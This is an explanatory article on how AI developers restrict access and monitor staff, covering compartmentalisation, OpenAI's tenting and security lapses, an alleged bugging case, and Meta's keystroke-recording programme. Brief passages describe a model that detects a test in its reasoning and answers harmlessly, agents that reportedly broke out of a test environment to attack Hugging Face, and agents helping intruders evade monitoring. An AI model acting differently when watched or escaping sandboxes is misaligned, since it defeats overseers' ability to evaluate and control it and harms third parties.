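# Staff monitoring, restricted access and single-person control at AI developers

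## What AI developers restrict, and whom they watch

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, each decide which employees may see, copy or alter a given model or document, and do some monitoring of staff to enforce those decisions. The restrictions are usually meant to prevent theft and misuse, but they also determine who can find out that a model is dangerous or that somebody has tampered with it.

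A restriction can limit who may know something, who may copy it, or who may change it. A ban on copying usually does little to hinder oversight, because someone can learn how a model behaves by putting questions to it without having the file. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that outsiders reached its most capable models through an API (a channel for sending requests to a program over a network), while the files stayed with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A ban on changing slows work, and in an emergency it may shut out the only engineer on duty who could repair a fault. A ban on knowing tends to hinder oversight the most, because people who do not know about a problem cannot object to it or report it, and will not think to ask for more access.

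This distinction is much less clear for an idea than for a file, because anyone who understands an idea already has a copy of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, treats this as the central difficulty. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design used in most current language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A developer that wants to protect its ideas therefore ends up restricting what people know.

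### What there is to restrict

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND warned in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse them. An overseer seldom needs a copy of the weights, but does need proof that the model now running is the one that passed the tests.

A competitor could imitate a model's architecture, or design, and an overseer needs to know it because some designs leave less of the model's reasoning in a form that people can read. Training code, with the recipes and know-how around it, can be worth more to a well-funded rival than any single model, because the rival can reuse it on every model it trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that each year, better algorithms have roughly tripled what a given amount of computing power can achieve.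 An overseer would read the same training code to learn what behaviour the training rewarded.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a deployed model. An edit to it takes effect without retraining, so anyone who wanted to slant the model's answers would have reason to edit it. An overseer therefore needs both the current text and the history of edits.

Developers also hold versions of their models without the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. A criminal would prefer such a version, but evaluators also need it to measure what the model could do if someone got round the refusals, and some employees may work with one every day. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term internal deployment for making a system available only within the organisation that built it, and note that such a system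 may lack protections that the public version has. They could not tell how carefully companies vet these systems because they lacked public evidence either way.

The other objects are records, namely chains of thought, test results and incident logs. A chain of thought is the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. A competitor can train its own model to imitate that reasoning, and an overseer can sometimes find in it a plan that the final answer does not show. An attacker learns from test results what a model would be good for, and an overseer learns whether the company had a warning before release. Incident logs would interest an attacker looking for weak points or a rival looking for embarrassments, but an overseer needs them to learn what went wrong in actual use rather than in testing.

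### The rules that limit access

Under a need-to-know rule, people get information only if a task requires it. Least privilege limits each employee or program to the permissions its task requires, so an engineer who repairs the billing page cannot access the machines that train the model. Compartmentalisation divides information by project, so employees see only the projects the company has cleared them for. OpenAI's staff reportedly call their version "tenting".

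These measures all reduce what one person can access, and two-party authorisation limits what that person can do with the access that remains. It is a technical rule that allows a sensitive action only when a second authorised person approves it, and Anthropic applies a form of it to its model weights. It is the most direct remedy for single-person control, in which one person can copy, change or direct a powerful system without anyone else's consent. Secrecy rules alone do not remove that control, and they may make it harder to notice because fewer people can see what the person is doing.

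Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for know-how, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Level 1 is meant to stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders acting alone, and level 5 a state that puts a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion into a single operation. At level 2, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, it documents its compartments, gives them codewords and has employees sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each. Level 4 adds encryption between compartments and requires two people, or a team, to be involved before anyone reaches the most sensitive material. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, all work on the protected ideas happens in approved secure locations, and the measures include on-site living quarters.

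The levels are based on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts in 2025. They are estimates of what protection would take, not evidence of what any developer does now, although the RAND team thinks most leading developers might already have the lower-level measures in place. The team also acknowledges that, at the top of the scale, the rule against belonging to two compartments hinders AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several fields.

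### How employers watch

AI developers need to enforce their access rules, which insiders could break most easily. Specialists disagree about who counts as an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reserves the term for a person who betrays trust in potentially harmful ways. The British government's authority on personnel security used a similar definition until 2023, when it widened the term to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The broader definition is more useful for AI developers because it includes contractors and chief executives and does not presume that the people being monitored have done anything wrong.

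Employee monitoring means recording or inspecting what staff do on devices, in messages or in the building. Access logs record which account opened, copied or altered which file, and when. Device software on an employee's laptop or phone can record file transfers and block memory sticks or screenshots, and more intrusive products capture keystrokes or the screen. Some software models each employee's usual behavior and flags departures from it, such as a midnight download from a project the employee left months ago. In message review, security staff or their software search email and chat. Cameras and badge readers show who entered which room.

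Logs are good at catching people who copy or change files, but they are much less useful for protecting ideas. When a researcher reads a design document she is allowed to see, the log shows a legitimate entry and can't record what she later tells people outside work. A company that wants to protect ideas is therefore drawn into monitoring its staff as well as its files. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, reviews of what employees publish, and screening as employees leave secure rooms. They also list "canary traps", which are planted falsehoods that can identify a leaker if they turn up outside the company.

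Whether these measures are worthwhile was among the most contested questions in the RAND study. The experts on both sides generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it would substantially reduce productivity and morale. There is little evidence to help answer the question. Martin and Mercer concede that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited empirical basis.

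Monitoring can also weaken oversight. Software that searches messages for leaks may flag an employee's complaint to a regulator as readily as a sale of secrets to a rival, and employees who know this may not complain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower reporting and protection at level 2, before the heavier surveillance begins. That order seems right, because a reporting channel introduced after monitoring has to regain the trust of employees who have already learned to keep quiet.

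### Six roles in an invented company

The table below shows who may do what at a small, invented developer. "Know" means to read something or, for the version without safeguards, to ask it questions. The right to copy or change something does not include the other rights. For instance, researchers can change the weights by training the model on the company's servers, but they cannot download them. The director sits on the board, which can dismiss the chief executive.

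| | Weights | System prompt | Version without safeguards | Chains of thought | Incident log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | change | know, change | know | know | – |
| Safety evaluator | – | know | know | know, copy | know |
| Security officer | copy | know | – | – | know, change |
| Chief executive | – | know, change | know | – | know |
| Director | – | – | – | – | know |
| Outside evaluator | – | know | know | know | – |

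Suppose the chief executive edits the system prompt so that the model stops mentioning a fault in one of the company's products. The security officer records the edit in the incident log. The safety evaluator reads the entry and complains to the chief executive. The director reads it too, and the board can ask for an explanation.

If the director loses access to the log, which is the only access the director has, everyone who can still read it either made the edit or works for the person who did. The outside evaluator may notice the new wording but cannot see who wrote it. The only people with the power to act on the abuse therefore do not see it. The company also gains almost no protection against theft, because the director could not copy the weights anyway. A rule that a second person must approve every edit might have prevented the change, provided that person felt able to refuse the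 boss.

If the outside evaluator instead loses access to the chains of thought, they could miss a problem in the model. For example, the model might write in its reasoning that the question looks like a test, then give a careful and harmless answer. The evaluator would see only the answer and pass it. The company's own safety evaluator could still read the reasoning, but the outside evaluator would have to rely on the company's account of it.

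### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, did much to set the pattern for compartmentalised work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where plants separated the explosive form of uranium, most of the workers did not know what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman, then a young group leader at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, described the resulting safety problem in *Los Alamos From Below*. His colleague Segrè insisted on visiting Oak Ridge because its staff kept getting their measurements wrong. He saw men wheeling a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material in the same way. The Army had calculated that the plant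 would never hold enough uranium for a bomb, but its officers did not know that water slows neutrons and so reduces the dangerous quantity to perhaps a hundredth. When Feynman came to fix the problem, a colonel wanted him to provide safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed, and Oak Ridge's engineers began to make their own calculations and redesign their plants. This is one man's recollection, told long afterwards and for effect. A writer for the American Nuclear Society is confident that the designers of K-25, one of the Oak Ridge plants, recognised the danger of an accidental chain reaction early on. Both accounts may be true, since K-25 was only one of several plants.

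Staff inside Los Alamos could discuss their work more freely. According to the US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium on the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, complained, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Feynman later got permission to tell a group of technicians what their calculations were for. By his count, they had completed three problems in the nine months before that and completed nine in the three months after. But Los Alamos also had spies. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* says that Soviet spying on the whole project probably saved the Soviet bomb programme at least 12 to 18 months. Security officers read the mail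 and listened to telephone calls, but they caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*. Openness alone does not explain the spying, since Oak Ridge had closed compartments and still had a spy. George Koval, an officer of Soviet military intelligence, worked there as a health physicist, measuring the radiation that reached the workers. According to a CIA review of his biography (2021), the job gave him a top-secret clearance and access to the entire complex, which he drove across every day in an Army jeep.

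## How OpenAI divides access to its projects

By April 2023 an outsider had broken into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, which summarises a New York Times report based on anonymous sources. Reuters later reported, in an investigation that the Indian Express carried in November 2026, that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had seen only channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that were open to the whole company. If that is right, the thief got no weights, and every employee could already read whatever the thief learned about GPT-4, whether or not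 their work involved it.

Executives told staff about the intrusion at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, and they also told the board. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell law enforcement either, because they did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government. The company therefore judged that question alone, though the authorities were better placed to investigate it. Some employees worried that a hostile state could get in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later fired, sent some directors a memo about Chinese infiltration. OpenAI told Jackson that it had found and fixed the fault.

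Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before the intrusion, and even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of those employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

By early 2024 OpenAI was advertising for someone to investigate its own staff, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The advert asked for experience with software that gathers logs from many systems in one place and with tools that model each user's normal behaviour. The investigator would combine data from various sources to detect insider threats, run discreet inquiries with the legal and personnel departments, and help install controls to stop data leaving the company. The advert is evidence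 of what OpenAI wanted to build, but it doesn't show how well any of it worked.

### Inside and outside the tent

OpenAI began to divide its research more strictly in the summer of 2024, the Financial Times reported a year later. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* both summarise that report. The company was then developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, under the codename Strawberry. Only employees with clearance for Strawberry could discuss it in shared parts of the office, and they had to stop or go elsewhere if anyone without clearance was within earshot. Staff called this "information tenting".

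Governments call clearing someone for a secret project "reading them in." Each clearance applies to one person and one project, so an engineer whom OpenAI had read in to Strawberry was not entitled to see another tent's work, however senior she was. The clearance also covers conversation, which folder permissions cannot restrict.

Some employees found the rules nearly impossible to work under. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. An all-or-nothing rule is especially awkward for someone whose work touches a project they don't belong to. Suppose a safety researcher wants to know only what behaviour the training of a new model rewards. If a manager gives her access to the whole project, she gets far more than she needs and becomes one more person who might leak it. If the manager leaves her out, she has to assess the model without knowing how the company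 trained it. Under least privilege, she would have access to just the part of the training code that she needs, which an all-or-nothing rule doesn't allow.

OpenAI has since refined the approach, according to McKay. Neither account of the Financial Times report covers who controlled access to Strawberry or whether safety staff were given it by default. These details matter more for oversight than the number of people with access, because a group of thirty that includes two safety researchers is better placed to notice a dangerous property than a group of three hundred that includes none.

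According to the same report, OpenAI also put fingerprint readers on some areas of its offices and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. For other systems it adopted a "deny-by-default" rule, under which a system can reach an outside network only if someone has explicitly approved the connection. A thief has to come to the building to steal from an isolated computer. A computer under the deny-by-default rule can still do useful work online, but a thief who has taken control of it cannot send a stolen file to his own server, because nobody has approved that server. These controls protect weights much better than a training method that a researcher can explain from memory.

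Both summaries connect the tightening with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models alarmed American developers in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers. DeepSeek had not commented on the accusation. The new measures would have done little to prevent distillation, which requires only the answers that a public model gives to any user. OpenAI said that it was investing more broadly in security and not reacting to any single incident. The dates partly support this explanation, because tenting began before DeepSeek's release and Dane Stuckey had already joined from the data-analysis company Palantir in October 2024 to run information security.

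### One repository for most of the code

In November 2026, Reuters described a much more open company. According to the same five people, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store (a "monorepo"). Many software companies do this because an engineer who changes a shared component can then find and repair everything that depends on it at once. At OpenAI, the sources said, anyone with access to the code could also see the details behind many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

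OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository did not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. One of the sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

These accounts can both be true. The word "much" in OpenAI's reply means that some sensitive work may have been outside the separate repositories, and the sources were partly describing earlier years. How well tenting worked depends on which code the company kept separate. If a tented project's code stays in the shared repository, colleagues who are not allowed to discuss the project can still read the code and learn how it works. Outsiders cannot tell how often that was possible.

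The shared repository also had an advantage that the employees did not mention in their complaints. An engineer who was uneasy about a project could look at its code without asking permission or telling the project's managers that she was worried. The plant staff at Oak Ridge had no such way to learn of the danger they were in. When a company breaks up an open repository, people are less able to discover problems by chance. The company can make up for this by giving safety staff their own right to read across the compartments, but this creates a few accounts that are especially attractive to thieves.

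Until recently, the repository's size and complexity gave it some protection. They didn't restrict who could read the code, but they made reading it slow, which may have put off some attackers. AI agents can now sift through that amount of code. Suppose a thief takes over the account of an engineer who works on billing. The account gives access to a huge number of files, and the thief doesn't know which of them describe the next model, especially if its developers use nicknames that no outsider would think to search for. Without an agent, he has to read for days while the access log records his activity, and someone in security might notice that a billing engineer is reading about training runs. With an agent, he needs far less time and expertise, because it can open files in bulk, infer from the surrounding code what a nickname refers to, follow references from one file to the next, and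 summarize what it finds.

Agents probably make the thief harder to spot as well. Software that flags unusual behaviour would once have picked out an account that read thousands of files in an afternoon, but that much reading looks normal if engineers routinely send agents through the code to find bugs.

In July 2026, the cybersecurity company Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and had gained access to some internal systems, including the shared repository. Hacktron AI sells security, so it has an interest in publicising such a success, but OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, did not deny the claim when Reuters asked. She said that OpenAI had thanked the researchers and taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

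Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, quote other independent researchers, besides Hacktron's, who had found bugs that let them view employees' internal communications. For a time, then, outsiders could read messages that a tented employee was not supposed to discuss with nearby colleagues. Other flaws would have exposed internal code and customers' chat logs. The researchers said that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

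Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test new models. Researchers often modified the sandboxes to suit their work, and nobody consistently checked whether a change had created a security flaw. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two employees had warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. In emails seen by the New York Times, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would be ready on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. They had enough access to find the problem and had reported it to the right people, but they had no power to delay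 the tests. According to employees who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device, folded into a length of toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He faces a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which the US Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded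 not guilty, and no court has yet tested the evidence below.

OpenAI's leaders used the room for their own meetings and for briefings with government officials. Employees discussed research, product plans and business development there, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Only executives and their assistants could book it, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter.

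The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* gives the fullest account of the criminal complaint. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked a productivity tool where the company's leaders met and where they received outside partners, and that he asked about building addresses, room capacities and calendars. Citing a court filing, Reuters reported that he had used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. None of this would have required him to break into anything, and a good internal search tool lets an employee look for travel plans without knowing which department keeps them.

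The complaint also covers a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used it to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder, make it start at the sound of speech, connect it to Wi-Fi and encrypt its memory card. The hardware was a small hobbyist circuit board with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, sold on Amazon for $24. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had advanced encryption and was designed to evade detection. If the allegations are correct, a chatbot helped write the software that accounted for most of that sophistication.

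OpenAI said it had used its own models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and that this had led it to a specific employee. It has not explained what records it gave the models or how much of the work investigators did themselves, and it did not answer the Los Angeles Times' questions. Its claim to have solved the case with AI, which it sells, is therefore hard to assess.

The conference room had no camera in late September, so there is no footage of anyone planting the recorder. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times that month, according to the complaint as reported in the Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI installed a camera in the room after finding the recorder, and on 5 October the camera filmed him going in and looking behind the television. Security staff opened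 a bag he had left unattended in another room that day and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes the 5 October footage as showing him planting the device. That does not fit the complaint, since OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier.

OpenAI's monitoring worked well once the company had a reason to look, and the stored footage and search records helped it identify a suspect within days. But those records had been accumulating throughout September, and no one appears to have acted on them at the time. Searching for a meeting room or walking past its door is almost always innocent, so software that raised an alarm at either would flag many employees who had done nothing wrong.

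Federal investigators discovered the larger failure only when they searched Alfozan's devices. Prosecutors wrote in a 23 November filing that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026". They wrote that many of these recordings involved possible trade secrets, according to the Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Some came with AI-generated transcripts, sorted by date and renamed by topic, and he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what looked like the terms of a confidential partnership between OpenAI and another company.

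According to the complaint, the recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days when staff found it, and OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card. Recordings from earlier in September must therefore have come from another device or an earlier visit. If prosecutors are right about the files, someone was recording OpenAI's meetings for weeks without the company noticing.

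When the arrest became public, OpenAI said that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. That may be true, but it doesn't cover the harm that prosecutors allege. Access controls and file logs protect stored material, but they don't stop a microphone from recording what people with the right clearance tell one another in a room they believe to be private. A recorder in such a room becomes more valuable as a company confines its secrets to fewer people and rooms.

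The government has been less sure about the motive, and prosecutors' filing of 18 October left open whether Alfozan wanted to advance his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to the Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They pointed to his frequent messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and to a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. One of his lawyers, William Pernik, said that the trip was booked beforehand, that the allegations were "wholly out of character", and that people should not draw conclusions from his client's nationality. In a filing of 20 November, the defence denied that he had any "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government and noted that he had given investigators access to his phone.

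A magistrate judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October but reversed that decision at a hearing on 24 November. In the week before the hearing, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Tse answered that there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now" and released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew, according to the Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The next day the government asked the court to return him to custody, and the court set a hearing for 3 December. So far, prosecutors have described evidence of secret recording in some detail but have not charged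 anyone with passing OpenAI's secrets to Saudi Arabia. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Linwei Ding's notes

In a comparable case at Google, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former software engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. He had been working secretly with two companies based in China, according to *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the US Department of Justice's 2024 announcement of his indictment.

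According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those to a personal Google account. The original files never left the company, and the new documents, with their new names, were much harder for monitoring software to recognise. He began in May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 files by May 2023. Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when he uploaded more to another account. It then reviewed his network activity and found the earlier transfers, about a year and a half after the first of them. A colleague had meanwhile scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while he was in China, so the door records wrongly showed him entering the building.

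Tenting would have reduced what Ding could read, perhaps by a lot, but it would not have stopped him from copying the material he needed for his job. Requiring a second person to approve large transfers might not have caught hundreds of small documents copied over a year. In both cases, the logs and cameras were more useful for reconstructing what happened than for stopping it. Google's records contained traces of the copying itself, whereas a recording kept on a personal computer leaves no entry in an employer's logs.

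### A quarter of the production engineers

OpenAI started to reorganise its security in August 2026, after the Hacktron intrusion and the attack on Hugging Face. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of securing the company's internal systems. He moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to a single anonymous source cited by Reuters, which did not report how many engineers that was or how long they were reassigned. Production engineers generally keep a company's live services running, so if the figure is accurate, the move took a lot of engineering time away from the products that pay for OpenAI's research.

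Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued publicly that the leaders of AI companies feel unable to make that trade. He wrote that competition is so tense that being fast matters more to them than being secure, even against America's most capable adversaries. The August reassignment is some evidence against his view, though it came only after two embarrassing incidents in July and years of complaints from staff. Widmann took recent events as a sign that the security programme was "doing its job".

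In early November, after Reuters had asked for comment on its investigation, OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint". Researchers from a start-up called Cathedral Systems would work alongside OpenAI's own teams, using its models to attack its defences. Days earlier, Cathedral had said that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a milder account, which listed business contacts and basic user records among the exposed data. According to the company's post in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws, with up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. Higher rewards should attract more reports, but they will help only if somebody acts on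 those reports promptly. According to the researchers who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues, OpenAI had failed to do so a few months before.

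## Meta's recording of its employees' computers

OpenAI's cameras and search records helped it investigate one of its own engineers. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, instead recorded its employees to teach AI models how people use computers. It began this program, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), in April 2026 and paused it about two months later, after an engineer reported that anyone at the company could open the recordings.

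### How the recordings would train an agent

Meta put the software on the work computers of its US-based employees. It captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots, according to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on internal memos. The software ran only on a list of work applications and websites. Gadget Review's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program After Internal Data Leak* names Google, LinkedIn, Slack, GitHub and Atlassian's project-planning and document-sharing tools. If that is right, the list covers most of what a software engineer reads and writes in a day.

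Meta wanted the data for agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. It told staff that its models were good at research and coding but still lacked some basic skills, such as choosing from drop-down menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

Suppose an employee books a meeting room by opening the calendar, clicking on a menu, picking a room and pressing a key to save. The software logs each click and keystroke, and the screenshots show what was on her screen at the time. Engineers can then pair each screenshot with the action that followed it. During training, the model predicts the action from the screenshot, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make her actual choice more likely. After enough examples from enough people, the model may be able to use a menu that wasn't in its training data. The recording doesn't include her goal, so a person or another model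 has to infer it before an agent can learn to follow an instruction such as "book a room for six".

This is the usual way to train a model from demonstrations. Meta has not explained how it used its recordings or whether it trained any model on them, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The method explains why Meta wanted screenshots as well as clicks, since a model cannot interpret a click without seeing what was at that point on the screen. The screenshots also make the data sensitive.

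Leak-detection software collects much the same material, but it is designed to flag rare departures from routine and must link activity to a specific account. Usually a small security team reads the alerts. Meta wanted records of the routine itself, and a model can learn to use a menu from data that doesn't identify the user. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* reported that a Meta spokesperson said the data was "not used for any other purpose", and that the company insisted managers had no access to it. But a leak investigator could have learned plenty from the same recordings, and the main thing preventing that was Meta's own policy on how they would be used. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reported that Meta's staff agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join. Probably few of them understood this as agreeing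 to have their activity used as training data.

### The protest and the thirty-minute pause

The day before the announcement, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff he wanted a company in which "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct, review and improve them. When an engineering manager later asked how to opt out of the recording, Bosworth replied that there was no way to do so on a corporate laptop. Meta was preparing to lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and many employees feared they were training their replacements.

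Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the programme at a company-wide meeting on 30 April, according to a recording described by Common Dreams (2026). He argued that Meta's employees were on average much more intelligent than the people a company could otherwise get to do such tasks. Models that learned from them, he said, would therefore improve at coding faster than those of rivals without thousands of strong engineers. He also told staff that "no human is looking at or watching" what they did on their computers.

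His argument supports learning from skilled people, but it doesn't show that Meta had to record them all day without their consent. Meta could have asked volunteers to work through set tasks on accounts filled with invented data. That would have taken up paid hours and captured less variety than real work, but it would have kept medical records and unreleased product plans out of the training set.

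Bansal (2026) reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that on 12 May, employees in at least five US offices put up flyers against MCI in meeting rooms and bathrooms and on vending machines. The flyers asked colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory". In Britain, where the software did not run, a group of Meta employees started a union drive over the layoffs and the company's monitoring.

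In *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, an online poster, zeroonetwothree, reproduced the text that the flyers asked people to sign. The petitioners wrote that they had asked which privacy reviews Meta had carried out, including one it requires before anyone processes employee data, and that nobody had shown them a completed review. They also alleged that some executives could opt out, which they took to mean that the company's leaders had little faith in the safeguards. A more charitable explanation is that executives' screens show some of the company's most confidential business. The petitioners warned that Meta would inevitably collect health information and social security numbers, and that these might be exposed. They pointed out that Irish regulators had fined Meta €91 million in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text.

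More than 1,000 people had signed by the layoffs on 20 May, and the total later passed 1,800. That is a little over 2 per cent of the 78,000 people Meta employed before the cuts, but many signed with their full names and job titles while Meta was choosing whom to dismiss.

At the start of June, Meta began letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) adds that only some staff could request an exemption and that Meta promised stronger privacy protections. The pause helped only if employees knew in advance when something private would appear, and it stopped only their own computer from recording. If an employee sent a colleague a message about an illness, the colleague's computer could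 still capture it.

### Why Meta stopped recording

In May, Reuters had reported that MCI was collecting more than Meta first described and storing it without encryption. A more serious fault, which left the data exposed, came to light on Thursday 18 June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president who oversees AI research, later told staff that engineers had issued a fix within four hours but that it hadn't worked, according to The Indian Express' *Meta halts AI training project tracking employees after internal security lapse*. On Monday 22 June, an engineer wrote in an internal security notice that anyone working at Meta could reach the databases. Meta announced the pause that day, but the tool was still recording in the afternoon.

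Reuters reviewed the internal documents, and The Standard published its report as *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues*. The exposed data included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people & performance data". One employee wrote that they, like many thousands of others, had opened personal tax and medical records on a work computer after Meta promised to protect the data and filter it aggressively. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale where 0 is the most severe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes*.

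The company said it had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data, which is weaker than a finding that no one had. When a system's settings give everyone access, a curious colleague leaves the same kind of log entry as an engineer with a work reason to open the data, and an investigator has to guess which is which.

Two months of protest had won employees a half-hour pause and, for some, the right to request an exemption, whereas the exposure stopped the recording within days. Kasriel said Meta would restart MCI only when it was confident in its data protection, and that it had already gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value. In mid-September MCI was still suspended, but Meta had not cancelled it. The company indicated that participation would be optional if MCI came back.

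### A second copy outside the compartments

The failure at Meta would matter even more at a company that relies on compartments to protect its research. Suppose a secret model design is in a document that only a few cleared researchers can open. When one of them opens it, recording software takes a screenshot and stores it in a database with its own list of permitted readers. Those readers may be engineers who train agents and have no clearance for the design. Nobody has broken the access rule on the original document, but there is now a copy that the rule doesn't cover.

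A filter could remove the screenshot if it recognised the document. Software can look for passwords and card numbers because they have regular forms, but an idea for a better training method looks like any other technical prose. It would be safer to keep the recorder off restricted projects altogether, but the company would then lose recordings of work by many of its best engineers.

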